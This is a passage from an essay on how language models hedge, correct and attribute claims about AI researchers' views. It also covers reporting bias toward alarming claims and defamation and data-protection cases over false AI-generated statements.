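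Readers may miss subtle differences between hedging words. They missed some of them in the headline experiments by Rachel Adams and colleagues, though people may read a chatbot's answer more or less carefully than a headline. If a model uses "reportedly", "apparently" and "allegedly" for three degrees of doubt, readers may not tell them apart. Naming the reason for the doubt is clearer, as in "I have only a newspaper's paraphrase of this interview."

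### Objections to hedging and correcting

**Hedging can hide a real warning.** A cautious model might summarize Hubinger's post as "Some observers have suggested that an AI researcher may have expressed concerns about possible risks." Nothing in that sentence is false, but it badly understates his warning by leaving out who he is, what he fears and how likely he thinks it is.

Hedging every attribution also makes the hedges useless. Suppose a model gives 100 attributions and 80 are right. If it hedges all of them equally, the user can't tell which 20 to distrust. If it instead hedges 30, of which 12 are right, 68 of the 70 it states plainly are right, or about 97%. The user can then rely on the plain statements with more confidence and knows to check the hedged ones.

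**A model may "correct" a true claim.** Hubinger's post is from September 2026, more than three months after Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends. Without a search, the model would have no record of the post whether or not Hubinger wrote it, so the missing record is not evidence against the user's claim.

Anthropic seems to have anticipated this kind of error about its own business. In June 2026, after Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends, it suspended two models to comply with export controls. The system prompt describes the suspension and includes an instruction that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Anthropic can't add a notice for every later event, so the general rule of neither confirming nor denying has to cover the rest. A model can follow that rule and still reject impossible claims. For example, if a user credits Minsky with a forecast made last month, the model can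 point out that he died in 2016.

**Corrections can distract from the question.** In one OpenAI example, a user says the Earth is flat. OpenAI prefers a short reply that gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up to one that apologises and lectures. If the user insists, the model keeps to the facts and stops arguing. This is OpenAI's judgement about how to treat people, not evidence of whether a gentle correction changes anyone's mind.

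A model can decide whether to correct an error by asking what depends on it. Suppose a user mentions in passing that Jacob Coxon spent three years at Anthropic, then asks what alignment means. His three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't affect the definition of alignment, so the model can just answer. If the user asks how well Coxon knows Anthropic, or is about to publish the claim, the model should correct the error.

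**Checking only alarming claims is a bias.** A model that demands a primary source for every prediction of doom, but repeats any reassurance it finds, will make experts as a group look calmer than they are. Checking only the reassurances will make them look more frightened than they are. A model should not turn Sam Altman's worst case into a prediction, and it also should not summarise his view as ">0%", which is weaker than what he said.

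Anthropic has a comparable rule for politicians. Claude should give every side the same effort and tone, with answers that differ "only where the facts differ". Researchers could test whether a model reports AI risk as evenly by writing pairs of attributions, one alarming and one reassuring, with equally good evidence for both, and counting the hedges. If the model hedged 40 of 100 alarming claims and 10 of 100 reassuring ones, it would be biased. Without matched evidence, the alarming claims might deserve more hedges because more of them are misquotations.

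### Defamation and data protection

Defamation law generally covers false statements of fact that damage an identifiable person's reputation. In the United States, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test is hard to apply to words that a program generated. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false AI statements about him, and Google failed to end the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving malice.

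Another American case involves a false attribution. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If he is right, Google's system made a false claim about Keene and made it more believable by wrongly attributing it to Wikipedia. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, but he has not yet proved his allegations.

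Two German courts have treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026). In June, Google was challenging a German ruling against it, MediaPost reported in *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

Most misattributed forecasts would make weak defamation cases, since moving someone's AGI date by three years rarely ruins a reputation. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation is broader. It requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and it gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A statement about what a named researcher believes is information about her, even if it does her no harm. Correcting it inside a trained model is difficult because there is no single entry to edit, so a company may have to filter the model's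 answers or train it further.
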